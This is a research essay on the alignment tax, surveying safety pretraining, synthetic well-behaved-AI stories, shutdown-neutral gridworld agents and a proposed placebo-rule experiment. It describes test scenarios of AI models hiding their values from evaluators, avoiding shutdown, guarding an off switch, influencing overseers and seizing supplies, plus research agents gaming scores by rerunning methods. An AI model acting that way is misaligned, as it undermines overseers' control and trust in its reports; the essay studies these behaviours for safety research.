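*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to SafeLM, a larger model with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had another language model rewrite the harmful ones with more context. One original page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching, with a copyright notice and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were. The worst pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The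 researchers also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when its own text was becoming dangerous.

These changes reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard language benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests.

A later comparison, *Can Native Safety Travel?* by Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is less favorable. It gave the same further training to SafeLM and to SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM then averaged 27.4 percent on tests of general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, well below SmolLM2. But the study also trained a copy of SmolLM2 by having it write answers to safety prompts while SafeLM corrected its predictions token by token. This copy averaged 48.2 percent and kept much of SafeLM's safety. Fine-tuning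 on mathematics raised the success rate of attacks against it by 5 points, compared with 11.6 points for a copy with conventional safety training.

If the copy learned the same restriction as SafeLM, that restriction can't account for the 20.8-point difference between them. SafeLM's low score would then be weak evidence of what the best restricted model could do. But we could attribute the difference to how SafeLM learned to be safe only if the two models had similar amounts of pretraining.

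### Stories about well-behaved AIs

The experiment closest to training on a goal that forbids gaining power is in *Alignment Pretraining*. It trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. For one model, about 1 percent of the text in both stages consisted of synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI is tempted to do something like deceive its developers or gain power, but behaves well. The documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

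The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. In others, the bad option lets the AI acquire resources or avoid being shut down. The share of bad choices fell from 45 percent to 9 percent on scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, and from 40 percent to 6 percent on scenarios that they didn't.

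Filtering out discussion of AI without adding anything reduced the first figure only to 31 percent, so adding good examples seems to have taught the models more than removing bad ones.

The researchers fine-tuned all the models the same way and tested them on seven benchmarks. The ordinary model averaged 0.49, while the model trained on synthetic text about well-behaved AIs throughout training averaged 0.45. Models that got this text only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage at the end, averaged 0.47.

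Starting early did not reduce the loss of capability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss comes from overwriting skills, since a model that starts late has more skills to overwrite. But the models that started early were also trained on about ten times as much synthetic text, which may have mattered more than the timing.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the drop that are unrelated to the restriction. Earlier researchers had chosen the web text mixture partly for its scores on four of the seven benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might lower those scores. The model that was trained on synthetic documents throughout also received the text in a different order.

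The paper's appendix contains a useful check on these explanations. The team also trained models on synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, and others on good examples added to web text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. The average scores were:

| Web text and synthetic documents | No documents | Throughout training | Midtraining only | Extra stage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
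| Ordinary web text, well-behaved AIs | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary web text, badly behaved AIs | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Filtered web text, well-behaved AIs | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Training on text about badly behaved AIs throughout lowered the average score by 3 points, nearly as much as training on text about well-behaved ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with the bad examples and to 0.55 with the good ones. A restricted goal probably didn't cause that loss, since it also occurred in the model trained on text about scheming AIs.

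This comparison is flawed because the model trained on the bad examples didn't end up unrestricted. After fine-tuning, and without any special instructions, it made the bad choice 27 percent of the time, less often than the ordinary model's 35 percent. The models given the bad examples late in training are a better comparison, since they still made the bad choice about 45 percent of the time. They scored 1 or 2 points higher than their counterparts trained on good examples. This is the best evidence in the study that the content of the good examples lowered scores.

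Even so, how much the good examples lowered scores depended on the surrounding text. Most of the difference between the late models came from MMLU, where the good examples lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.47 and the bad ones hardly changed it. With filtered web text, the good examples left MMLU at 0.52. They lowered the score on an easy science test from 0.85 to 0.74 when added throughout ordinary web text, but raised it from 0.83 to 0.84 with filtered text. On school arithmetic, however, they lowered the score more with filtered text.

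These swings could be chance. A model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so we don't know how much scores would vary between models that differed only in their seed. The researchers cite work suggesting that training is surprisingly stable from seed to seed. If that holds here, the swings come from how the synthetic documents interact with the rest of the data, and the restriction has no single effect on scores independent of that data.

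As in Canale's experiment, the models only had to pick between two written actions. The researchers say models of this size can't carry out long projects, so they measured what the models tend to choose rather than what they would do.

### When the safety text arrives

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining*. They included this material in one model's training from the beginning. They trained two others only on safe web text for the first 20 or 60 percent of training before adding this material, and a fourth only on safe text throughout.

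| Safety material begins | Average of seven tests | Trivia | School arithmetic | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| After 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 48.2 |
| After 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 47.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 48.4 |

Here, introducing the safety material early appears to give a slight advantage, nearly all of it from two of the seven tests, trivia and arithmetic. On the other five, the model trained without the safety material did best by a small margin.

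The trivia scores plausibly reflect how much factual material each model trained on. The rewritten pages keep the facts from the harmful originals, while a model trained only on safe text gets those pages in neither form. A model that starts on the rewritten pages earlier has more chances to learn their facts. If so, the benefit comes from covering more subjects, and an unrestricted model could get it by training on the originals.

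This comparison doesn't include an unrestricted model, so we can't tell whether one would have done better still. All four models were trained with either safety material or filtered data, so the differences between them measure the effect of timing, not an alignment tax. The paper's safety charts show variation over five random seeds, but those seeds were used to sample answers from a finished model, so the charts don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

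With ordinary sampling, the models that started on the safety material after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal representations. The restriction may shape how a model represents the world, as one would expect if the restriction and the representations develop together, but the study found no sign that this made the model less able.

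*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more dramatic example of how much the data can matter. The researchers invented a small world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause good or bad health outcomes. A model may describe a drug's effects, including side effects, but must refuse to name the drug that would cause a given harm. The researchers wrote all the training text themselves, so they knew exactly what each model was trained on. They trained models with 135 million weights from scratch on several versions of the text.

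When every sentence that mentioned a harmful outcome was removed from the training text, attacks on the model almost always failed. But its accuracy on harmless questions was only 53.9 percent, compared with 73.5 percent when more of the text was kept. Another model was trained on text that kept the sentences about side effects and had short safety judgments inserted at regular intervals. Its accuracy was 75 percent, and attacks succeeded 7.6 percent of the time when the attacker supplied the start of an answer and 2.2 percent of the time after further fine-tuning.

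The two models had nearly the same restriction and no old skills to overwrite, yet their scores differed by 21 points. The restriction itself didn't require a model to lack information about side effects, so most of the first model's loss in score came from how it was trained and was avoidable.

### Agents rewarded for indifference to shutdown

Reinforcement learning lets researchers change a model's goal more directly than changing its training text does, because they can write the restriction into the reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) did this with small coin-collecting agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They wanted agents that wouldn't resist being shut down. Such resistance is a common worry about advanced AI because an agent that keeps running can usually achieve more.

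The restriction rules out preferring one running time over another. Running time is a kind of resource, so this resembles a ban on gaining power but is narrower. An agent with this goal could still pile up coins, but it would not prefer a longer run in which to collect them.

The agents live in gridworlds, small boards of square cells. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right. Some cells contain coins of different values, and one contains a button that delays shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a follow-up study by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the agent normally has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

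An ordinary reward pays the value of each coin, so an agent learns to press the button every time. The researchers' alternative groups many runs on the same board into a series. In run number i, a coin of value c pays

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most an agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The number of lengths available is k, and a counts how many earlier runs in the series had the same length as this one. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward for a length is smaller once the agent has chosen it more than its fair share of the time.

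Suppose a series has two runs, each with one of two possible lengths, and the agent always collects everything it can. With λ at 0.9, the first run gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.95, if its length is the same as the first, and 0.9^(−1/2), or about 1.05, if its length is different. An agent that always presses the button gets a total reward of about 1.95. Alternating would give about 2.05, but the agent can't remember the first run or tell the two apart. Its best policy is to press the button at random half the time, which gives an average total of about 2.00.

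The researchers score the agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice among run lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the run and the sum covers every possible length l. With two lengths, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0 and an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. Picking one of them 90 percent of the time gives 0.47.

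Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l).

Coins collected later count for slightly less, which makes little difference here. In the example, an agent that takes the coin worth 2 in every short run and the coin worth 4 in every long run has a Usefulness of 1, no matter how often it presses the button.

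Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the most reward over a series of two or more runs gets the highest possible score on both measures. They then trained ten agents with this reward and ten default agents with the ordinary one, all starting from random movement on a single board. Cullen and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, with five random seeds for each.

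| Test | Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar board | Default | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| | Neutral | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| New boards, PPO | Default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| | Neutral | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| New boards, A2C | Default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| | Neutral | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The restriction seems to reduce performance slightly on the familiar board, but the neutral agents did better than the default agents on the new boards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorizing the training boards too closely.

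Thornley and colleagues also considered the worry that neutral agents might learn more slowly, because they have to play each board many times while default agents can move on to new ones. This didn't happen in the gridworlds. They suggest that an agent learns from every run both to vary its run lengths and to collect coins.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on written versions of the game. It reached a Neutrality of 0.966. It also reached a Usefulness of 1.000, as the default version did, but took considerably longer to get there. Because the model was already trained before fine-tuning, we can't infer from the delay how hard the goal would be to learn from scratch.

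The language models were also tested on whether the restriction carried over to a different situation. In 100 new scenarios, a model could influence a human overseer to get a higher expected reward, but doing so would reduce human oversight. The default version influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time and the neutral version 47 percent. A post on a later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that the training roughly halved the average chance of influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The models had therefore learned only part of the intended restriction, so the perfect Usefulness score is weaker evidence than it appears that the restriction does little to reduce performance.

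### The coins that Usefulness leaves out

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that these scores leave out the main cost. Usefulness compares an agent only with others whose runs have the same length, so it doesn't count the coins the agent missed by not making its run longer.

In the example with two coins, a default agent that always presses the button collects 4 per run. A perfectly neutral agent collects 2 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 3. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the more distant coin were worth 100 instead of 4, the neutral agent would average 51 and the default agent 100, and both would still have a Usefulness of 1.

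Thorstad says that the loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable, which is true of the number of coins. But when there are two lengths, the loss can't exceed half of what the default agent collects, because the neutral agent still takes the better length half the time. If there were ten lengths and only one was worth much, the loss could approach 90 percent.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent that did best on average coins would always choose the longer run, a preference they were trying to train away. The two sides agree about what the agents do but disagree about whether the safety is worth the lost coins, which depends partly on how likely advanced agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for that danger need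 much stronger assumptions and evidence.

Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather not have paid. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly does its best for each length of run while ignoring its own influence on that length.

The comparison works less well as a criticism of the agent's reasoning. The tax dodger is making a mistake by his own standards because he wants to stay out of jail, whereas a neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer run, so it loses nothing by its own standards when the run is short. The agent does collect fewer coins, but a person hired to collect coins without favoring either length would also average 3.

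Thornley and colleagues don't expect a more advanced agent to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, most actions only change the chances that the agent runs for a longer or shorter time. They argue that a neutral agent with a few other sensible traits would not give up anything to shift those chances. Cullen and colleagues describe a rule that such an agent could follow: add up the value of an option under each possible length of run, and ignore how likely each length is.

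Suppose an agent can spend effort guarding its off switch. If it does, a long run is 90 percent likely, and it collects 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long one. If it leaves the switch alone, a long run is 50 percent likely, and it collects 2 coins in a short run and 10 in a long one. Guarding the switch yields 8.2 coins on average, and leaving it alone yields 6. Under the rule, the agent compares 1 + 9 = 10 with 2 + 10 = 12, so it leaves the switch alone. It gives up 2.2 coins on average, which is again an output cost. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents trained in gridworlds would follow this rule when the length of a run is uncertain.

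### Exact shortfalls in small worlds

In the gridworlds, unlike in any language model experiment, we can work out the best possible scores. On a single small board, the best neutral agent picks a run length at random and then follows the best route for that length. Its Usefulness is 1, and so is that of the best default agent and of the best agent hired to follow the same rule.

The output cost and the skill deficit are therefore both zero on this measure, and the four-part identity has no unknowns left. For the familiar board it gives

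0.936 − 0.900 = 0 + 0 + 0.100 − 0.064.

The measured gap of 0.036 is the 0.100 lost to training minus the baseline slack of 0.064, and none of it comes from the goal. But researchers who knew only the two scores couldn't have ruled out a small handicap.

For the PPO agents on new boards, the same calculation gives

0.667 − 0.742 = 0 + 0 + 0.258 − 0.333.

Here the tax is negative because the default agents fell further short of perfection than the neutral ones. This second calculation is a little less certain because it assumes that some network of the same size, with the same amount of training, could solve every new board perfectly. That seems likely for boards of at most 25 cells, but nobody has proved it.

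Counting coins changes the output cost but not the skill deficit. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, the best unrestricted agent averages 4, while the best neutral agent and the best hired agent both average 3. The output cost is therefore 1 coin, and the skill deficit is still zero.

The choice of test boards can also change whether the tax is positive or negative. On the boards that Cullen and colleagues used for training, the default agents were more useful than the neutral ones. A researcher who tested only those boards would have reported a positive tax, even though the same agents, with the same goals, showed a negative tax on new boards.

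In a larger world, nobody could calculate the best scores exactly. The reward would still work, because it needs only a rough value for m. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m, Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even if one length offered ten times as many coins as the other. Measuring a shortfall requires a more accurate value. If an agent collects 7 coins where the true maximum is 8, it falls short by 1, but a researcher who believed the maximum was 10 would report a shortfall of 3.

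## Experiments that hold compute and method fixed

Two agents that obey the same rule in the same world have the same best possible score. Researchers can therefore look for a skill deficit by comparing the agents' actual scores, without knowing the best possible one, even in worlds too large to solve exactly.

Suppose a laboratory trains language-model agents to run a simulated factory that makes steel goods, and scores them from 0 to 100. It wants to know whether the goal of never gaining control of the local steel supply makes an agent worse at running the factory. None of the studies described so far answers this question, but researchers have already tried most of the parts such an experiment would need.

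### What "fixed compute" can mean

Sun and colleagues measure the usual alignment tax by comparing a model with a version of it that has also had safety training, so the second model has had more training than the first.

Extra training can hide a loss in performance. Suppose an agent's score rises by 2 points whenever its training compute doubles, and the laboratory uses 20 percent more compute to teach it the steel rule. If this extra training improves factory work as much as ordinary training does, it raises the score by 2 × log₂(1.2), or about 0.5 points, which is enough to offset a real loss of half a point.

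Fixing total training compute can instead lower the score. If training on the rule uses a fifth of the total and teaches the agent nothing about factories, the score falls by 2 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.6 points. This drop looks like a handicap, although the goal itself has not harmed the agent's skill.

The laboratory could also hold constant the compute used to train the restriction. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for a different kind of extra training in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models on sequences of brackets for 500 steps before ordinary pretraining, which added about 5 percent to the compute and raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on model size. Other models were trained on ordinary text for the 500 extra steps, and scored between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above models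 with no extra steps, so most of the gain seems to come from the brackets. But equal compute can mislead if one rule takes longer to learn than another, because an agent that has barely learned its rule may lose hardly any performance.

Two methods can train on the same number of examples and still use different amounts of compute. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a reasoning model on refusals that the model wrote itself. A rival method, SafePath, normally uses fewer examples, so the researchers retrained it on ThinkSafe's prompts. It still gave harmful answers 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for ThinkSafe. However, SafePath adds only one short sentence to the start of the model's reasoning, while ThinkSafe uses whole refusals with their reasoning. The two methods may therefore have trained on quite different amounts of text, with ThinkSafe getting more training from its longer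 examples.

Finally, the experiment should hold fixed the compute an agent uses when it runs. Suppose an agent may write 1,000 tokens before each step, and checking a plan against the steel rule takes 200 of them. That leaves 800 for planning, so the agent may run the factory worse. If the laboratory removes the cap, the agent can write 1,200 tokens and lose no points, but it costs 20 percent more to run.

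The strong thesis compares agents with equal resources, so the experiment should give every agent the same total training compute and the same compute in use. Every agent should also spend the same share of its training learning a rule, so that none gets more practice at factory work. The comparison agents therefore need a rule too, preferably one that has no effect on the factory.

### A placebo rule

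The real rule is "never gain control of the local steel supply," and the placebo is the same sentence with "glass" in place of "steel." Obeying the placebo doesn't reduce the factory's output, because the factory doesn't use glass. The two rules are equally long and require the same judgments about what counts as control.

Learning any rule may disturb an agent's other skills. If the real rule and the placebo do this equally, the disturbance cancels when the laboratory subtracts one agent's score from the other's. Baseline slack, a term of the four-part identity, largely cancels too, because the agents share a training method and a budget. The remaining difference contains the real rule's output cost, its extra training cost and any skill deficit that only it causes. Because a deficit caused by every rule would cancel, the laboratory also needs a third group of agents with no rule, to show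 how much the placebo itself lowers scores.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which studied how training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave badly in general. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a model on good answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed. These models showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so fine-tuning on those prompts wasn't enough to cause it.

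*Form, Not Content?* (2026) studied whether small programming models can learn to repair their errors. One version of a model trained on 1,964 pairs of tasks and their errors, and the other on 1,964 pairs shuffled so that each task had the wrong error. Even then, the two sets didn't have exactly the same length or vocabulary.

An agent will also try to break the steel rule more often than the glass rule. As it learns by trial and error, it will often try to take over the steel supply and lose reward for it, but it will rarely try this with glass. Training therefore has more to correct under the steel rule. The laboratory can narrow this difference by adding equal numbers of written examples about steel and glass, but it probably can't remove it, because a useful habit is harder to unlearn than a useless one.

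### Tasks where power helps and tasks where it doesn't

The laboratory can test both groups of agents on two kinds of task. The ten-step and four-step factory tasks from earlier would do, because controlling the supply raises output in the first and lowers it in the second. Suppose the average scores are:

| | Power useful | Power useless |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo rule | 80 | 70 |
| Real rule | 67 | 69 |

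The real rule costs 13 points where power is useful and 1 point where it is useless. The difference of these differences is

(80 − 67) − (70 − 69) = 13 − 1 = 12.

Subtracting the 1 point removes any side effect of training that harms performance on both kinds of task equally. The remaining 12 points are still not evidence against the strong thesis, because they include the output cost.

The subtraction also assumes that side effects lower the scores on both tasks by the same number of points. If training under the real rule lowered every score by 10 percent, an 80 would lose 8 points and a 70 would lose 7, leaving a 1-point contrast unrelated to power. Using tasks with similar starting scores reduces this problem.

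### The paid-to-obey comparison

Arbital's story about the aliens compares an agent that loves paperclips with one that makes them for money. A laboratory experiment needs an agent like the second, which follows the steel rule under a contract but doesn't have it as a goal. The contract, written into the agent's instructions, offers a reward for each unit, but nothing at all if the agent ever gains control of the steel supply. Training gives rewards on the same terms.

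The agent meant to lack the restricted goal should train on many contracts, because training only on the contract that forbids control of steel might give it that goal. Some contracts forbid control of steel, some forbid control of glass, some forbid nothing, and a few pay extra for taking over the steel supply. This agent learns to do whatever the current contract rewards. The agent meant to have the goal trains on the same contracts, but its training rewards it for leaving the steel supply alone under all of them.

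The paid agent can work under either rule, so it adds two rows to the table:

| Agent | Rule | Power useful | Power useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the rule as a goal | Placebo | 80 | 70 |
| Has the rule as a goal | Real | 67 | 69 |
| Paid to obey | Placebo | 80 | 70 |
| Paid to obey | Real | 69 | 70 |

For the paid agents, the difference in differences is (80 − 69) − (70 − 70) = 11. They lose these 11 points without having the goal. If they are about equally well trained under both rules, then 11 of the 12 points are output cost, which leaves 1 point.

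Comparing the two kinds of agent under the real rule is simpler still:

paid agent's score − goal-holder's score = skill deficit + goal-holder's training cost − paid agent's training cost.

Both agents work under the same output rule, so that rule no longer contributes to the gap between them. The agent with the restricted goal scores 2 points lower on the task where power is useful and 1 point lower on the task where it is useless, which leaves the same 1-point difference as before. But the strong thesis rules out a general deficit as well as one tied to power, so the laboratory shouldn't discard the loss that appears on both tasks. That loss might be training damage or a real handicap.

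Both agents should read the same instructions. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) points out that adding worked examples to a prompt changes its length as well as its content, and recommends comparing the examples with random text of the same length. In the factory, the goal-holder can read the whole contract, even though it would keep the rule without a contract.

### Checking that training installed the goal

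The laboratory can check the agents' goals by offering both a contract that pays extra for control of the steel supply. The paid agent should take over the supply, and the goal-holder should not. If neither takes it over, training has probably given both agents the goal. If both take it over, neither has the goal, and comparing them can't show how much the goal handicaps an agent.

A program can record every takeover in a simulated factory, which is more reliable than asking the agents about their values. Even rare takeovers can distort the average score. If a goal-holder takes over the supply in 5 percent of its runs and gains 11 points each time, its average rises by 0.55 points, enough to hide just over half of a 1-point deficit. If the laboratory instead scores every takeover as zero, as the contract specifies, an agent that averages 67 points loses about 1 point by taking over in 1.5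 percent of runs. The laboratory should therefore report the takeover rate alongside the scores.

The check also needs situations that didn't appear in training. Domingues and colleagues drop test questions from a model's training domain, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it reveals nothing new. For the steel rule, the laboratory could test whether an agent still declines control when it comes through an exclusive supply contract or a company the agent secretly owns.

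### Several methods, each tuned equally hard

The comparison between paid agents and goal-holders still includes the effects of training each kind, which cancel only if they are equal. They may not be equal, because a method that suits one kind of agent may not suit the other. The laboratory should therefore train each kind in several ways, put equal effort into each method, and compare the best results from each kind.

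Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models with six training objectives while keeping the data and settings the same. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, a Llama model trained with an objective called ORPO solved 60.0 percent of test problems, and 8.7 percent of attacks on its safety training succeeded. With a technique called inoculation prompting, the same model solved 73.5 percent of the problems, and 9.3 percent of attacks succeeded. A laboratory that had tried only ORPO would have overestimated by more than 13 points how much accuracy it had to give up for roughly this level of safety. The amount of training also mattered, since the objectives hardly differed in safety after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens.

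Using identical settings for both methods can favor one of them, since a learning rate that works for one objective may be too high for another. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs to find good settings. Suppose all trials are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 trials will then be about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 150 about 2.6. A laboratory that tried 150 versions of the paid agent and 10 of the goal-holder would find the paid agent ahead by about 1.1 points, even though the two are equally good. Retraining the best version of each with new random seeds would remove this false gap.

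Even a very thorough search depends on which methods it may try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test ways of reducing sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each method could train a model with 2 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one processor. The study disqualified any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The compute per method and the permitted tax were therefore the same in every search, while the range of permitted methods varied:

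| Methods the search could try | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with any data the agents could construct | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus a term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| No limit on the method | 26.4% |

The safety gap is the distance between the original model's score and a perfect one. Supervised fine-tuning closed about 6 percent of it without reducing the model's ability, and the unlimited search closed more than four times as much under the same conditions. The fine-tuning result alone could therefore wrongly suggest that closing more of the gap requires losing ability. The search's best method created a better teacher by pushing the model's internal activity away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate that teacher.

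The size of this difference partly reflects the scoring, because the study combined its tests with a geometric mean, which one poor result can drag down. On one test, supervised fine-tuning with public data closed 41 percent of the gap and the unlimited search closed 68 percent. On another, they closed 1.5 and 33 percent. Each search also ran only once, on one small model, and the researchers didn't try these winners on tests the search hadn't used. In another search, where agents worked on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winner closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test but only 2.0 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

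The outcome also depends on which costs count as unacceptable. When the agents worked on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-weight model, the best result scored 48.0 but failed the study's checks because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The best result that passed every check scored only 21.6.

Chen and colleagues also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

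### How many agents the experiment needs

Two training runs with the same data and method still produce slightly different models by chance, because they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the initial weights and often the order of the data.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point from seed to seed. The laboratory wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true contrast of 1 point, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A difference of differences combines four averages, each with its own noise, so the number of runs behind each average must be about

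n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / contrast)² = 4 × 7.84 × 1 ≈ 31.4.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Rounding up gives 32 runs for each average, or 128 models if each model contributes to only one average. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100-hours and cost $35,000 each. At those rates, 128 models would take roughly 2.6 million H100-hours and cost about $4.5 million. Detecting a contrast of half a point would cost four times as much. A contrast that used all eight scores in the larger table would need 63 runs for each score, or 504 models.

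Comparing paid agents with goal-holders on one kind of task is much cheaper. It involves only two averages, so 16 agents of each kind would be enough to detect a 1-point gap. A laboratory with a limited budget should probably start with this comparison, since the strong thesis rules out a deficit on either kind of task.

The number of runs needed also depends on the standard of success. Under Yudkowsky's 95 percent standard, if a paid agent scores 69, the goal-holder could score about 3.5 points lower and still meet the standard. With a spread of 1 point, three or four agents of each kind should be enough to detect a gap that large. The smaller gaps that matter under Christiano's standard take far more runs to detect.

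### Published estimates of the spread

Real figures can replace the assumed spread of 1 point. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their initial weights. Putting their final spreads into the formula, again for a 1-point contrast, gives:

| Test | Standard deviation | Runs per average | Models for four averages |
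|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.39 | 5 | 20 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.49 | 8 | 32 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.87 | 24 | 96 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.75 | 97 | 388 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 2.04 | 131 | 524 |

The number of runs needed therefore varies by a factor of about 26 depending on the test. The two noisiest tests, HumanEval and COPA, are short, with 164 and 100 questions. The MMLU figure may be misleading, because these models scored about 26 percent, barely better than guessing. The smallest designs would need a few more runs than the formula gives, because it treats the spread as known.

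These models were all trained on their data in the same order, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds in models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order was fixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) analyzes fifty pretraining runs of small models and finds performance largely stable. Both findings may be right, because the spread varies so much from test to test.

Fine-tuning can add more noise. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents further trained a model with 4 billion weights, and most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points. The largest, on programming, was 6.9. With a standard deviation of 3 points, each average would require 283 runs, although each run would take far less compute than pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the fine-tuning seed and found that the difference between runs was about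 twice as large as the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 questions.

Some noise comes from testing rather than training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that a single finished model's scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed for generating answers changed. The laboratory can reduce this noise by testing each model repeatedly, without training more models. If training contributes a spread of 1 point and testing a spread of 5, the variance when each model takes the test once is 1² + 5² = 26, and each average needs more than 800 training runs. Averaging 100 tests per model lowers the variance to 1 + 25/100 = 1.25, and 40 training runs are enough.

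A model's score also varies between versions saved near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC-Challenge scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 versions of a model with 1 billion weights. Averaging over these versions removes some of the noise without further training, but it can't correct for a seed that made the whole run slightly better or worse. The researchers also trained 20 models with different initial weights or data orders, and found that tests whose scores varied more between late versions tended to vary more between seeds. A single run can therefore roughly show the laboratory which tests are too noisy to use.

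### Sharing models and early training

The figure of 128 models assumes that each one takes only one kind of test, but the same model can do both factory tasks. The laboratory then needs two groups of 32 instead of four, which halves the bill to 64 models and about 1.3 million hours. If a lucky seed raises a model's scores on both tasks, subtracting one from the other removes some of that luck. When the two scores have a correlation of r, each group needs

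n = 4 × 7.84 × (1 − r)

models. With r = 0.5, two groups of 16 are enough, for 640,000 hours. With r = 0.8, two groups of 7 would do, for 280,000.

Starting both kinds of agent from the same seeds may help in a similar way. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with three seeds. The ordinary models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains from brackets were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gains varied about half as much as the scores, though three seeds are too few to tell how reliable this is.

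The agents could share most of their training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a model that was 90 percent trained and completed its training three times, using different data each time. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. If the laboratory trained 64 agents this way, it would run the first 90 percent only once, and the total would be 18,000 + 64 × 2,000 = 146,000 hours.

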